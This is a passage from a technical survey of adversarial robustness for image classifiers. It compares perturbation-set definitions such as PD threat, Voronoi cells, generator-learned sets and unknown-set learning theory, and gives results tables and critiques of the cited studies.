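*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) sets a smaller ℓ∞ limit for unimportant pixels than for important ones. This is nearly the opposite of PD-S, which leaves the background free because changes there are unlikely to alter the label. Work on certified robustness has also moved towards limits that depend on direction. For example, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise whose strength differs between pixels.

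PD-W, a weighted version, multiplies the distance to x̃ by a weight between 0 and 1, which is low for similar classes. With a weight of 0.25, a change reaches a threat of 1 after an eighth of the distance to x̃ instead of half. A classifier therefore doesn't need to be as stable between an English foxhound and an Irish wolfhound as between a foxhound and a fire engine.

To get the weight, Muthukumar and colleagues compare classes by pixel distance, DreamSim and their positions in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. They square the lowest of the three scores. Using DreamSim gives up one advantage of the basic method.

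### Scoring existing networks on a smaller set

Muthukumar and colleagues tested six robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, first with AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255, and then on the part of that ball that also meets a PD limit. They didn't train a network on PD sets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | ℓ∞ only | With PD | With PD-S | With PD-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
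| ConvNeXt-L | 25 | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| Swin-B | 12 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| XCiT-L12 | 4 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

They interpret the higher scores as a sign that the PD limit removes unsafe changes. But removing any changes from a set, safe or unsafe, can only raise true robust accuracy. A useful control would be a smaller ℓ∞ ball that raises the average score by the same amount as the PD limit. The change in ranking is more interesting, since XCiT-L12 gains 13 points and overtakes ViT-S-ConvStem.

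Part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. AutoAttack searched the whole ℓ∞ ball, and the researchers then projected its result into the PD set. A change that fools the network can stop working once the projection shrinks it, even if a different change inside the smaller set would succeed. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks often give lower and more accurate figures, and they leave those attacks and effective training methods to others.

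The size of the limit is also a problem. As the test is defined, the PD limit is also 16/255, or about 0.06, so a change can go only about 3% of the way towards any selected image. Theorem 1 concerns a threat of 1, but a limit of 1 would have excluded almost nothing here. Changing each value by at most 16/255 can take a picture halfway to another only if the two differ by no more than 32/255 per value (as a root mean square), and photographs of different things usually differ by more.

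### Training inside Voronoi cells

With β = 1/2, a change has a PD threat of at most 1 exactly when it leaves the image at least as close to x, in ℓ2 distance, as to any selected image of another class. In the example with (4, 0) and (0, 2), the limits δ₁ = 2 and δ₂ = 1 are the lines halfway between x and those points.

This region is a kind of Voronoi cell. The ordinary Voronoi cell of a training example contains every input closer to that example than to any other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) had already trained networks on such cells in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, so their results are the best available guide to how training on PD sets might work.

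They argue that balls leave too much space uncovered. Suppose class A has examples 1.5 apart along a line, and class B has examples directly opposite on a parallel line 2 away. Balls of radius 1 are the largest that don't overlap balls from the other class. Midway between two class A examples, the balls extend only 0.66 from class A's line, but the boundary between the classes should be at distance 1. The Voronoi cells reach that boundary everywhere.

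The gap grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare two parallel flat surfaces, again 2 apart, and ask how many training examples would guarantee correct answers within a distance ε of each surface. Every point on a surface needs a training example within

- √(1 − ε²) for training on balls of radius 1
- 2√(1 − ε) for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example

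At ε = 0.5 these distances are 0.87 and 1.41. If the surfaces have 20 dimensions, balls need roughly 18,000 times as many examples as cells. This is a worst case, because it assumes that a network trained with balls may classify points outside them in any way. Real networks usually classify those points sensibly, and in experiments with two-dimensional surfaces the difference in accuracy was small. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, accuracy was 0.99 with cells and 0.94 with balls when the space had 10 extra dimensions, and 0.92 with cells and 0.87 with balls when it had 500.

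The training method needs no radius:

1. For each training image, find the ten closest images in every other class.
2. Take a step that raises the network's loss.
3. If the new image is closer to one of those neighbours than to the original, cancel the step and stop.
4. Otherwise, take another step.
5. Train the network on the final image with the original label.

Images of the same class don't limit the set, because a perturbation that crosses into their cells doesn't change the label. Using the closest images also makes overlaps between classes less likely than PD's selection does.

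The next table compares the results with networks trained on ℓ∞ balls. The averages cover a range of ℓ∞ attack sizes.

| Training | MNIST, average accuracy | MNIST, accuracy at 0.4 | CIFAR-10, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks from Mądry and colleagues | 0.67 | 2.6% | 0.29 |
| Ball of radius 0.4, 150 epochs | 0.76 | – | – |
| Voronoi cells | 0.81 | 76.3% | 0.29 |

The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues was trained at a radius of 0.3, and up to that radius the two methods are almost equally robust. The second row is a fairer comparison, since a larger ball closes more than half of the gap in the average. On CIFAR-10 the cells gave no overall gain. They made the network less accurate on clean images and more robust to large changes, as a larger radius shared by all examples would.

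Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested only a one-step attack and a basic iterative one, so the real robustness could be much lower. Their score of 76.3% at radius 0.4 would be a doubtful achievement even if it held up. When Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within that radius, people labeled 88% of them differently. On digits like those, a classifier that agreed with people would keep the original label on at most about 12%. A much higher score suggests that the classifier ignores changes that matter to people or that the attack was weak.

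### Does a straight line between two images say anything about labels?

Moving in a straight line from one picture to another produces a cross-fade, in which both pictures are partly visible. PD threat and Voronoi cells assume that the label changes about halfway. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) tested how people label such blends. Mixup is a training method that blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. People's answers didn't consistently match the blended labels, and people often gave some probability to classes that neither picture belonged to. The middle of the line may therefore include a stretch where the picture shows neither class clearly, and half of that stretch would lie inside each example's set.

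Measuring change along straight lines causes the same problem with movement as ℓp norms do. Suppose the training data in the earlier example of a white line on a black background include a blank image as a separate class. Erasing the line has a PD threat of 2, because it goes all the way to the blank image. Moving the line one pixel to the right also has a threat of 2, because it turns every white pixel of the original line black. Both changes are outside the set, although only erasing the line changes the label.

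Photographs are less extreme. For the lionfish photograph, a strong change of perspective had a PD threat of 0.80 and an elastic distortion had a PD threat of 0.25, so the set includes both.

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, measure robustness within each example's Voronoi cell, limited to a ball of radius ε. The sets of different examples never overlap, so accuracy and robustness on the training data don't conflict at any radius. As the radius grows without limit, the only fully robust classifier is the nearest-neighbour classifier, apart from inputs exactly on the edges of cells. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) also uses Voronoi cells, to find that classifier's decision boundary.

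A network that learned the cells perfectly would therefore be a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels. If the training data contained only the original line and the blank image, the network would label the shifted line "blank", because the blank image is closer. More training images with lines in other positions would fix this. MNIST's training images come much nearer to covering the variation within each class than CIFAR-10's do, because the digits are centred and vary less than photographs. This may be why cells helped only on MNIST.

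Cells also can't remove label changes from a small ball. Kim and colleagues point out that cells make no difference when the ball's radius is less than half the smallest distance between examples. If the cells consider only other classes, the distance that matters is between examples of different classes. Yang and colleagues found that this distance was usually more than 16/255 on CIFAR-10, so ℓ∞ cells would leave nearly every ball of radius 8/255 intact, including the images that people relabelled. Cells can keep a much larger set from including known examples of another class, but deciding which smaller changes are safe requires other information.

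## Can the set be learned from examples of real variation?

Nobody has a simple formula for how fog or a change in lighting alters a photograph, but people can collect examples. Wong and Kolter train a generator on such examples and define the perturbation set as the images it can produce from the original. Unlike balls and Voronoi cells, this set is based on changes that actually happen to photographs.

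### From pairs of images to a set

The method starts with pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x with the same label. The remaining steps are:

1. Train a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model with three networks, on the pairs. The encoder takes both images and outputs a latent code, a list of numbers that describes the change. The decoder g takes the code and the original image and rebuilds the changed image. The prior network takes only the original and predicts which codes are likely for it.
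2. Put the encoder aside and limit the codes to a ball around the prior network's prediction.
3. Define S(x) as everything the decoder produces from x and a code in that ball.
4. Train a classifier on the worst image in S(x), which PGD finds by adjusting the code instead of the pixels.

The encoder and the prior network each output a normal distribution over codes z. Training the autoencoder maximises

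E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x))

where q is the encoder's distribution and p(z | x) is the prior network's. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the two distributions close, so that codes chosen without access to x̃ still produce plausible changes.

If μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation from the prior network, the perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

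Every image has the same radius ε, but the prior network moves and stretches the ball for each one. Suppose a code has two numbers, the first controlling fog and the second blur, and ε is 2. The prior network might give these values for two photographs:

| Photograph | μ | σ | Range of fog codes | Range of blur codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Portrait | (1, 0) | (0.2, 1) | 0.6 to 1.4 | −2 to 2 |

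The street's set covers a wide range of fog, while the portrait's covers a wide range of blur. The decoder also uses the original image, so the same code can change different pixels in different photographs. These differences come from the changes in the training pairs. Unlike a Voronoi cell, the set doesn't shrink when an image of another class is nearby.

Wong and Kolter choose ε by encoding held-out pairs, measuring how many standard deviations each code lies from the prior network's mean, and taking the largest distance. For their CIFAR-10 data this is 28, although half of the codes lie within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2, so a few extreme pairs determine the radius for every image. They prefer a set that is too large to one that understates the possible attacks. This makes sense for testing, but in training an oversized set may add wrongly labelled images.

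### Two tests of a learned set

Wong and Kolter propose two ways to check a learned set against recorded changes. One is the necessary subset test, which the set passes for a pair (x, x̃), with error δ, if it contains an image within distance δ of x̃. PGD can estimate this error by searching for the code that best reconstructs x̃.

A set containing every possible image would pass the previous test perfectly, as the researchers' group, Locus Lab, points out in its walk-through of the method. The sufficient likelihood test therefore evaluates typical outputs, using random codes drawn from a normal distribution cut off at radius ε. The average likelihood of x̃ under these outputs must be at least δ. In this model, a low average squared error between the outputs and x̃ guarantees a high likelihood, so Wong and Kolter report that error instead.

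The table gives mean squared errors on test images. The errors are best compared within a row. The last column gives the largest error PGD found in the set.

| Changes in the training pairs | Radius | Closest output | Random output | Furthest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation, resizing and shifts | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise up to 0.3 | 28 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, blur, weather and digital effects | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
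| Indoor scenes, lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The method learns structured changes much better than noise. For ℓ∞ noise, the generator's closest output is hardly better than a random one, so it can't reproduce a particular noise pattern. An ordinary ℓ∞ ball contains every such pattern exactly and remains the better choice for noise.

A few examples per image may be enough to learn the set. With only one transformed version of each MNIST digit, the closest output had an error of 0.10, about the same as with unlimited versions, though random outputs were somewhat further from the target.

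Two theorems connect these tests to the autoencoder's training objective. They assume that training has brought the average squared reconstruction error on a pair to at most E, and the KL divergence in coordinate i of the code to at most Kᵢ/2. Let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution.

- Theorem 1: some code within B·r + √(ΣKᵢ) of the centre gives an output whose squared error is at most E/(1 − α). The constant B depends on the Kᵢ.
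- Theorem 2: random codes within r give an average squared error of at most H·E/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ and also depends on r.

The average error under the encoder's distribution is at most E, so when α = 0.5, the central region holding half of the probability must contain a code with error at most 2E. The bound on the divergence keeps that region close to the prior network's ball. As E and the Kᵢ approach zero, the radius in Theorem 1 approaches r and the error approaches zero.

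Wong and Kolter concede that real autoencoders may not reach these limits. On CIFAR-10 the total divergence averaged 69, and H grows exponentially, so Theorem 2 probably gives a very loose bound. The measured errors are more informative. The theorems also apply only to pairs that meet the thresholds, so they don't guarantee that a new photograph's real variations will be in its set.

The two tests also don't limit how far away the furthest output can be, which matters because adversarial training looks for extreme cases. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide at its base, the average error is below 0.01, but the maximum is 100. A large maximum isn't always a fault, since two rotations of the same digit can be far apart in pixel distance. But neither test checks whether an output still has the original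 label.

### Corruptions on CIFAR-10

For their main experiment, Wong and Kolter used 12 artificial corruptions of every CIFAR-10 image, including motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. This gave 600,000 training pairs. They trained the classifier with seven PGD steps at the full latent radius of 28 and tested it with 50 steps at smaller radii.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. "New corruptions" are Gaussian blur, spatter and increased colour saturation, none of which appeared in training.

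| Training | Clean | The 12 corruptions | New corruptions | Attacked, radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| With the 12 corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| With random outputs of the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
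| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

At radius 10.2, adversarial training on the learned set gives 55.6% robust accuracy, compared with 17.8% for training on the corruptions themselves. At radius 3.9, the corresponding figures are 66% and 37.2%. The paper's text incorrectly compares the 66% with the 17.8% from radius 10.2.

Clean accuracy is only 0.6 points below ordinary training, a much smaller loss than adversarial training at 8/255 usually causes. Training on random outputs of the generator does just as well on clean and corrupted images as training on the worst ones, so the benefit there comes from the generator's variety. For example, it can blend fog into blur and produce corruptions of intermediate strength. Searching for the worst output helps mainly under attack.

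Each type of corruption occupies its own range of distances in the latent space. A ball of radius 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog, so the 66.1% robust accuracy at radius 3.9 is weak evidence of robustness to those weather corruptions. Wong and Kolter report no robust accuracy at the full radius of 28, and they used PGD rather than a more varied set of attacks.

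The attack also uses the same generator as the training, which favours networks trained on its outputs. The result on the 12 actual corruptions doesn't have this problem, and adversarial training on the learned set still beats training directly on the corruptions there, by 90.3% to 87.7%.

### Changes in lighting

Wong and Kolter also used photographs of about a thousand indoor scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. No lighting condition counted as the original, so they trained the generator on random pairs from the same scene. On CIFAR-10, training on random pairs had produced a less accurate learned set than always starting from the unmodified image.

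This table shows the percentage of correctly labelled pixels. A radius of 7.35 contains half of the recorded lighting changes, a radius of 8.81 contains three quarters, and 17 is the full radius.

| Training | Real lighting changes | Attacked, radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| All recorded lighting | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
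| Random outputs of the generator | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Compared with training on the real photographs, adversarial training raises accuracy at the full radius from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowers accuracy under real lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%. At radius 7.35, the gain is 1.4 points. Training on the generator's random outputs gives worse results than training on the real photographs by every measure, unlike on CIFAR-10.

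The gain at the full radius is also hard to interpret. Wong and Kolter observe that attacks at radius 17 start to cast dark shadows that obscure objects. A person might not be able to identify the material in those shadows either, so some of the extra accuracy may come from guessing what they hide. For ordinary changes in lighting, this experiment supports training on the photographs.

### Learning without pairs

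Pairs are easy to make when software applies the corruption, but photographing the same street in sunshine and in snow takes patience. Other methods need less closely matched data and rely on stronger assumptions:

| Method | Data for the generator | Assumption about labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paired autoencoder | The same scene before and after a change | The recorded changes and those between them keep the label |
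| Model-based training | Two unpaired collections, such as sunny and snowy signs | Translating between the collections keeps the label |
| Adversarial mixing | One collection of images | Some parts of the latent code don't affect the label |
| Attribute-based training | Images and a generator that can vary chosen attributes | Those attributes don't affect the label |

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generator to translate images from one collection into the other. It uses MUNIT, an existing image-translation system that separates an image's content from its conditions. The generator G(x, δ) keeps the content of x and takes the conditions from δ, a list of two to eight numbers, each between −1 and 1. One value of δ might add light snow and another a blizzard. The perturbation set is all the images G can make from x. *Algorithms for Adversarially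 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this approach as a shift away from norm-bounded changes.

In one experiment, Robey and colleagues trained generators on road signs in clear and mildly degraded conditions. They then trained classifiers on clear, labelled signs and their generated variations. The two baselines also had labelled signs in mild conditions. All the classifiers faced much worse conditions in the test, with these accuracies in per cent at the highest severity:

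| Condition | Ordinary training | Norm-bounded adversarial training | Model-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

A generator can also work on images unlike those it learned from. Robey and colleagues trained one on ten ImageNet classes and used it to train a classifier for fifty others. The classifier's accuracy on images with artificial snow rose from 20.9% to 31.1%. Combining separate generators for brightness and contrast raised accuracy on brighter, lower-contrast images of house numbers from 13.6% to 49.9%.

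The method in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) needs only one collection of images. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent code has coarse and fine parts. For faces, the coarse part controls features such as pose, and the fine part mainly controls the colours. For each training image, the method finds a code that reproduces the image, keeps the coarse part, and searches for a fine part that makes the classifier fail. The search starts from five random fine parts and stays close to each.

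This raised the accuracy of a smile detector on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removes about a fifth of its errors. Random fine styles gave 90.36%, and ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255 gave 89.29%. The test used unmodified photographs, so a large perturbation set improved clean accuracy here. The improvement depends on the task. Changing the fine styles can also add make-up to a face, so a make-up detector trained with the same set would learn from wrongly labelled images.

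Attribute-based methods vary properties that people can name, such as lighting or viewing angle, to find values that the classifier handles badly. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes such attacks as much weaker than pixel-level ones, especially when few attributes are available. It therefore combines attribute changes with adversarial noise, which also covers the fine noise that generators reproduce poorly.

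### Random variations or the worst one

These experiments give conflicting results on whether to train the classifier on the worst generated image or on random ones. Robey and colleagues usually got better results from random sampling. When they trained a classifier to read house numbers despite changes in brightness, increasing the gradient search from one step to ten lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%. Training on the hardest of ten random variations gave 82.6%.

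Gowal and colleagues show when a search is worth the trouble. They coloured MNIST digits red, green or blue and trained StyleGAN on collections with different shares of red. They then used each generator to train a simple linear classifier. Its accuracy on test digits in all three colours was:

| Generator's training digits | Random styles | Worst style found |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
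| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

When colours are balanced, random sampling covers them all and works slightly better than the search. When green and blue are rare, random sampling seldom produces them, but the search finds them because the classifier gets them wrong. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where random outputs were enough for ordinary corruptions and the search helped only under attack. Sampling therefore seems sufficient for common weather and lighting, while a search is more useful against an attacker or for rare conditions.

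### Missing variation and altered labels

The main objection to learned sets is that they cover only the changes the generator can produce. A generator that always returned the original image would fail the necessary subset test, because its outputs would be far from the recorded changes. But the test can't detect that a generator misses a kind of change nobody recorded.

Robey and colleagues tested how much the generator's quality matters by training classifiers with copies of one generator saved at different stages of its training. The earliest copy produced random noise, and a classifier trained with it did about as well on real images as an ordinarily trained one. Later copies gave steadily more robust classifiers. Researchers can therefore detect a poor generator by testing the classifier on real images, but only if those images include the conditions in which people will use the classifier.

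The three new corruptions on CIFAR-10 are a weak test of this. Accuracy on them was nearly as high as on the 12 used in training, but one of them, Gaussian blur, closely resembles the defocus blur in the training set. The road signs are a harder test because the generator was trained only on mild conditions. The classifier's accuracy in snow fell from 88.0% at moderate severity to 70.7% at the highest, so what the generator learned from light snow carried over only partly to heavy snow.

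Altered labels are harder to detect. Robey and colleagues train the generator, without labels, to make its outputs match the second collection as a whole. Suppose 50% of the sunny signs are stop signs but 80% of the snowy ones are. To match the snowy collection exactly, the generator would have to turn other signs into stop signs in at least 30% of the images, and the classifier would learn the wrong label for each. MUNIT makes this less likely by separating content from conditions, but Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees accurate outputs. If both collections had the same class proportions, the generator would not have to change any signs to match the second, but balancing the collections requires labels that the method otherwise doesn't need.

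Paired data avoid this problem for the recorded changes, but the generator also produces images between and beyond them. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter looked at sample pictures and judged that the attacked images were still reasonable corruptions. The shadows in the lighting experiment show why the full radius needs a closer check. A cut-off based on human agreement could limit the latent radius too, but a single limit might still be too large for some images. The prior network stretches each ball to fit likely changes, regardless of where the label changes.

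## What can be learned when the set is not known in advance?

A generator trained on recorded changes can't cover changes that nobody recorded. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked what a learning algorithm can do with even less information. In their setting S(x) can be any set at all, and the learner has no formula, distance or generator for it. It has ordinary labelled examples and one of these kinds of access to an attacker:

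| Access | What the learner receives | What it tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack oracle | For any classifier and example, a point in S(x) that the classifier gets wrong, or confirmation that none exists | Low robust error over the whole set |
| Imperfect attacker | A changed input, which may fail to fool the classifier even if another would | Low error against this same attacker |
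| Live attacker | Each changed input that someone sends to the classifier in use, then its true label | Few successful attacks in total |

An oracle is a procedure the learner can query without seeing how it works. Whoever builds a perfect oracle has to specify the perturbation set inside it, so the set is unknown only to the learner. PGD is an imperfect attacker because it can miss the worst point in the set.

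### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

What can be learned depends on the class of classifiers the learner chooses from, such as all networks with a given architecture. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In the grey-square task, a threshold classifier labels a square "light" if its brightness is at least t. Any single square can get either label, depending on t, but no threshold labels the darker of two squares light and the lighter one dark, so the VC dimension of threshold classifiers is 1. In ordinary learning from random examples, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

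The Littlestone dimension is defined by a harder game. In each round, an adversary picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then announces the true label. The labels announced so far must all fit at least one classifier in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner.

If the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can start with a brightness of 0.5 and announce the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. If it announces "light", the threshold is at most 0.5, and the next input is 0.25. Each round halves the range of possible thresholds but never exhausts it, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With only 256 possible thresholds, the halving ends after eight rounds and the dimension is 8.

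Montasser and colleagues prove that a class of classifiers can be learned with a perfect attack oracle, for arbitrary perturbation sets, exactly when the class is online learnable, meaning that its Littlestone dimension is finite. Threshold classifiers on a continuous line do not meet this condition, although they are among the easiest classifiers to learn from random examples.

The proof uses fixed data and many possible perturbation sets, each suited to a different threshold. The learner has to find out which set applies, and each query gives it only a little information. With n thresholds, it needs at least log₂(n − 1)/2 queries, even if it knows the exact distribution of unmodified inputs. That is about 4 queries when n is 256, and the number grows without limit as n does.

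The difficulty depends on an adversary that can choose points with unlimited precision. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) cites earlier proofs that the VC dimension is again what matters if the adversary is "smoothed", which prevents it from choosing exact points.

### CycleRobust, step by step

The simplest algorithm of Montasser and colleagues, CycleRobust, turns any online learner into a robust one:

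1. Start with the online learner's first classifier.
2. Go through the training examples, querying the oracle about the current classifier on each one.
3. If the oracle returns a point that the classifier gets wrong, give that point to the online learner with the original label, and continue with the updated classifier.
4. Repeat until the classifier gets through all the examples without a failure.

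Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, the training data are a dark square at 60 and a light one at 130, and the hidden perturbation sets have a radius of 30. The online learner always picks the middle of the thresholds still possible.

| Pass | Square | Threshold | Oracle's answer | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark, 60 | 128 | Robust | 1–256 |
| 1 | Light, 130 | 128 | Wrong at 110 | 1–110 |
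| 2 | Dark, 60 | 55 | Wrong at 80 | 81–110 |
| 2 | Light, 130 | 95 | Robust | 81–110 |
| 3 | Dark, 60 | 95 | Robust | 81–110 |
| 3 | Light, 130 | 95 | Robust | 81–110 |

After six queries, the classifier is robust on both squares, and the learner still doesn't know that the radius is 30.

Every failure is a mistake by the online learner. If the class has Littlestone dimension L, the best online learner makes at most L mistakes, so the algorithm needs only about L passes. To get a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, CycleRobust needs

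- a number of examples m proportional to (L + log(1/δ))/ε
- about m·L oracle queries.

This few examples are enough because the final classifier depends on at most L of them, the ones that caused updates, and the rest act much like a test set. These bounds assume that some classifier in the class has no robust error. Without that assumption, a related algorithm guarantees only that robust error is at most twice the lowest in the class, plus ε.

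A second algorithm replaces L in the number of examples with an expression based on the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension d\*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. However, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with d and d\*. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a polynomial number would be enough, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows that a polynomial number, still multiplied by L, is enough.

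His improvement comes from a new method for known perturbation sets. It draws many random resamples of the training data, finds a classifier with no robust error on each, and takes a majority vote. Training a single classifier this way is the idealised form of adversarial training, and it can fail badly on new data even when d is 1, because the classifier may be wrong somewhere in the perturbation set of almost every new example. But classifiers trained on different resamples tend to be wrong at different points, so most of them are right at any given point.

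Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently found a similar voting method and extended the strongest form of the result to data on which no classifier is perfectly robust. Whatever the size or shape of a known set, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning needs in the worst case. A set can still be a poor choice, because the guarantee compares the learner with the most robust classifier in the hypothesis class, and that classifier may also be poor if the sets for examples with different labels overlap.

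### When the true set is one of several candidates

People usually know something about the likely changes. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the true rule for S(x) belongs to a known collection of candidates.

The easiest case is a nested collection, such as ℓ∞ balls of unknown radius. If some classifier is perfectly robust for the true rule, the learner needs no attacker and can pick the largest candidate for which some classifier has no robust error on the training data. For the squares at 60 and 130, that is a radius of 34, which also covers the true radius of 30. The radius can vary between examples, as long as the candidates can be ordered so that no ball shrinks from one candidate to the next. The number of examples proven sufficient is proportional to d·2^d, so the guarantee is weak for complex classes.

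If no classifier is perfectly robust, a learner that has only examples can fail even when the candidate sets are nested. In the earlier two-point data, class A is at 0 and class B is at 0.20. The accurate classifier has no robust error at a radius of 0.05, but at 0.25 its robust error is 50 points higher than that of the classifier that ignores its input. A learner that doesn't know the radius therefore risks an error 50 points above the best possible, whichever of the two it chooses. A perfect attack oracle solves this problem by letting the learner test which candidates are too small.

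| What the learner knows about the set | Is some classifier perfectly robust? | Is an oracle needed? | Condition on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact set | Not required | No | Finite VC dimension |
| One nested collection | Yes | No | Finite VC dimension |
| One nested collection | No | Yes | Finite VC dimension |
| Several nested collections, such as balls in four norms | Yes | Yes | Finite VC dimension |
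| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Finite Littlestone dimension |

Learning is harder when each example has its own unknown radius than when all examples share one. Lechner and colleagues place one example of class A at −3 and one of class B at 3, with unknown radii a and b that add up to at most 6. If a is 2 and b is 4, the balls meet at −1, and only a boundary there is robust on both examples. If a is 4 and b is 2, the boundary has to be at 1. No finite number of oracle queries can find the exact boundary in every case, and any error makes the classifier fail on one of the two examples.

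One solution is to let the learner abstain. It trains one classifier as if only the left example could change and another as if only the right one could, each with the largest possible radius. It answers where the two classifiers agree and abstains where they disagree, which is between the two examples. An attacker can't cause a wrong answer but can still cause a refusal. Lechner and colleagues count a refusal as an error only when the input is unmodified. This rule is reasonable for a system that can pass difficult cases to a person, but less so for a car approaching a stop sign.

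### Training on several sets at once

If there are only a few candidate sets, a network can train on all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes two strategies that attack each training image in several ways. The "max" strategy trains on the perturbed image with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of the perturbed images. The max strategy amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the union of the sets.

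They prove that the sets can conflict even when each is manageable alone. Their proof uses the kind of data described earlier, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.06 reverses the weak features, while an ℓ1 attacker, whose changes can total at most 2 across all features, can use that whole amount to flip the strong one.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ℓ∞ radius 0.06 | Accuracy, ℓ1 radius 2 |
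|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Strong feature only | 90% | 0% |

On these data, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. ℓ∞ noise conflicts with rotations and translations in nearly the same way.

The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on several types of change usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained and tested on one type. The results were worse on MNIST, where their network for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes seemed robust under gradient-based attacks, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

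A model that is robust to each set separately may still be vulnerable to combinations of them. For a linear classifier, robustness to perturbations from each of two ℓp balls implies robustness to blends of those perturbations, and the CIFAR-10 networks behaved much the same way. However, a blend of ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation was a stronger attack than either alone.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improves the attack used in training. The max strategy runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and compares the results at the end. The paper's method, multi steepest descent, compares the norms at every step. From the current image, it tries an ℓ∞ step that changes every pixel value by the same amount, an ℓ2 step along the gradient, and an ℓ1 step that concentrates on the most influential values. It projects each result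 into the ball for its norm and continues from the one with the highest loss.

| Dataset | Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Best simple combination | Multi steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 2.0, 10 | 42.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The percentages are robust accuracy over the union of the three balls. The gains are large, but they show only that the earlier training handled the union badly. The model still misclassifies more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack.

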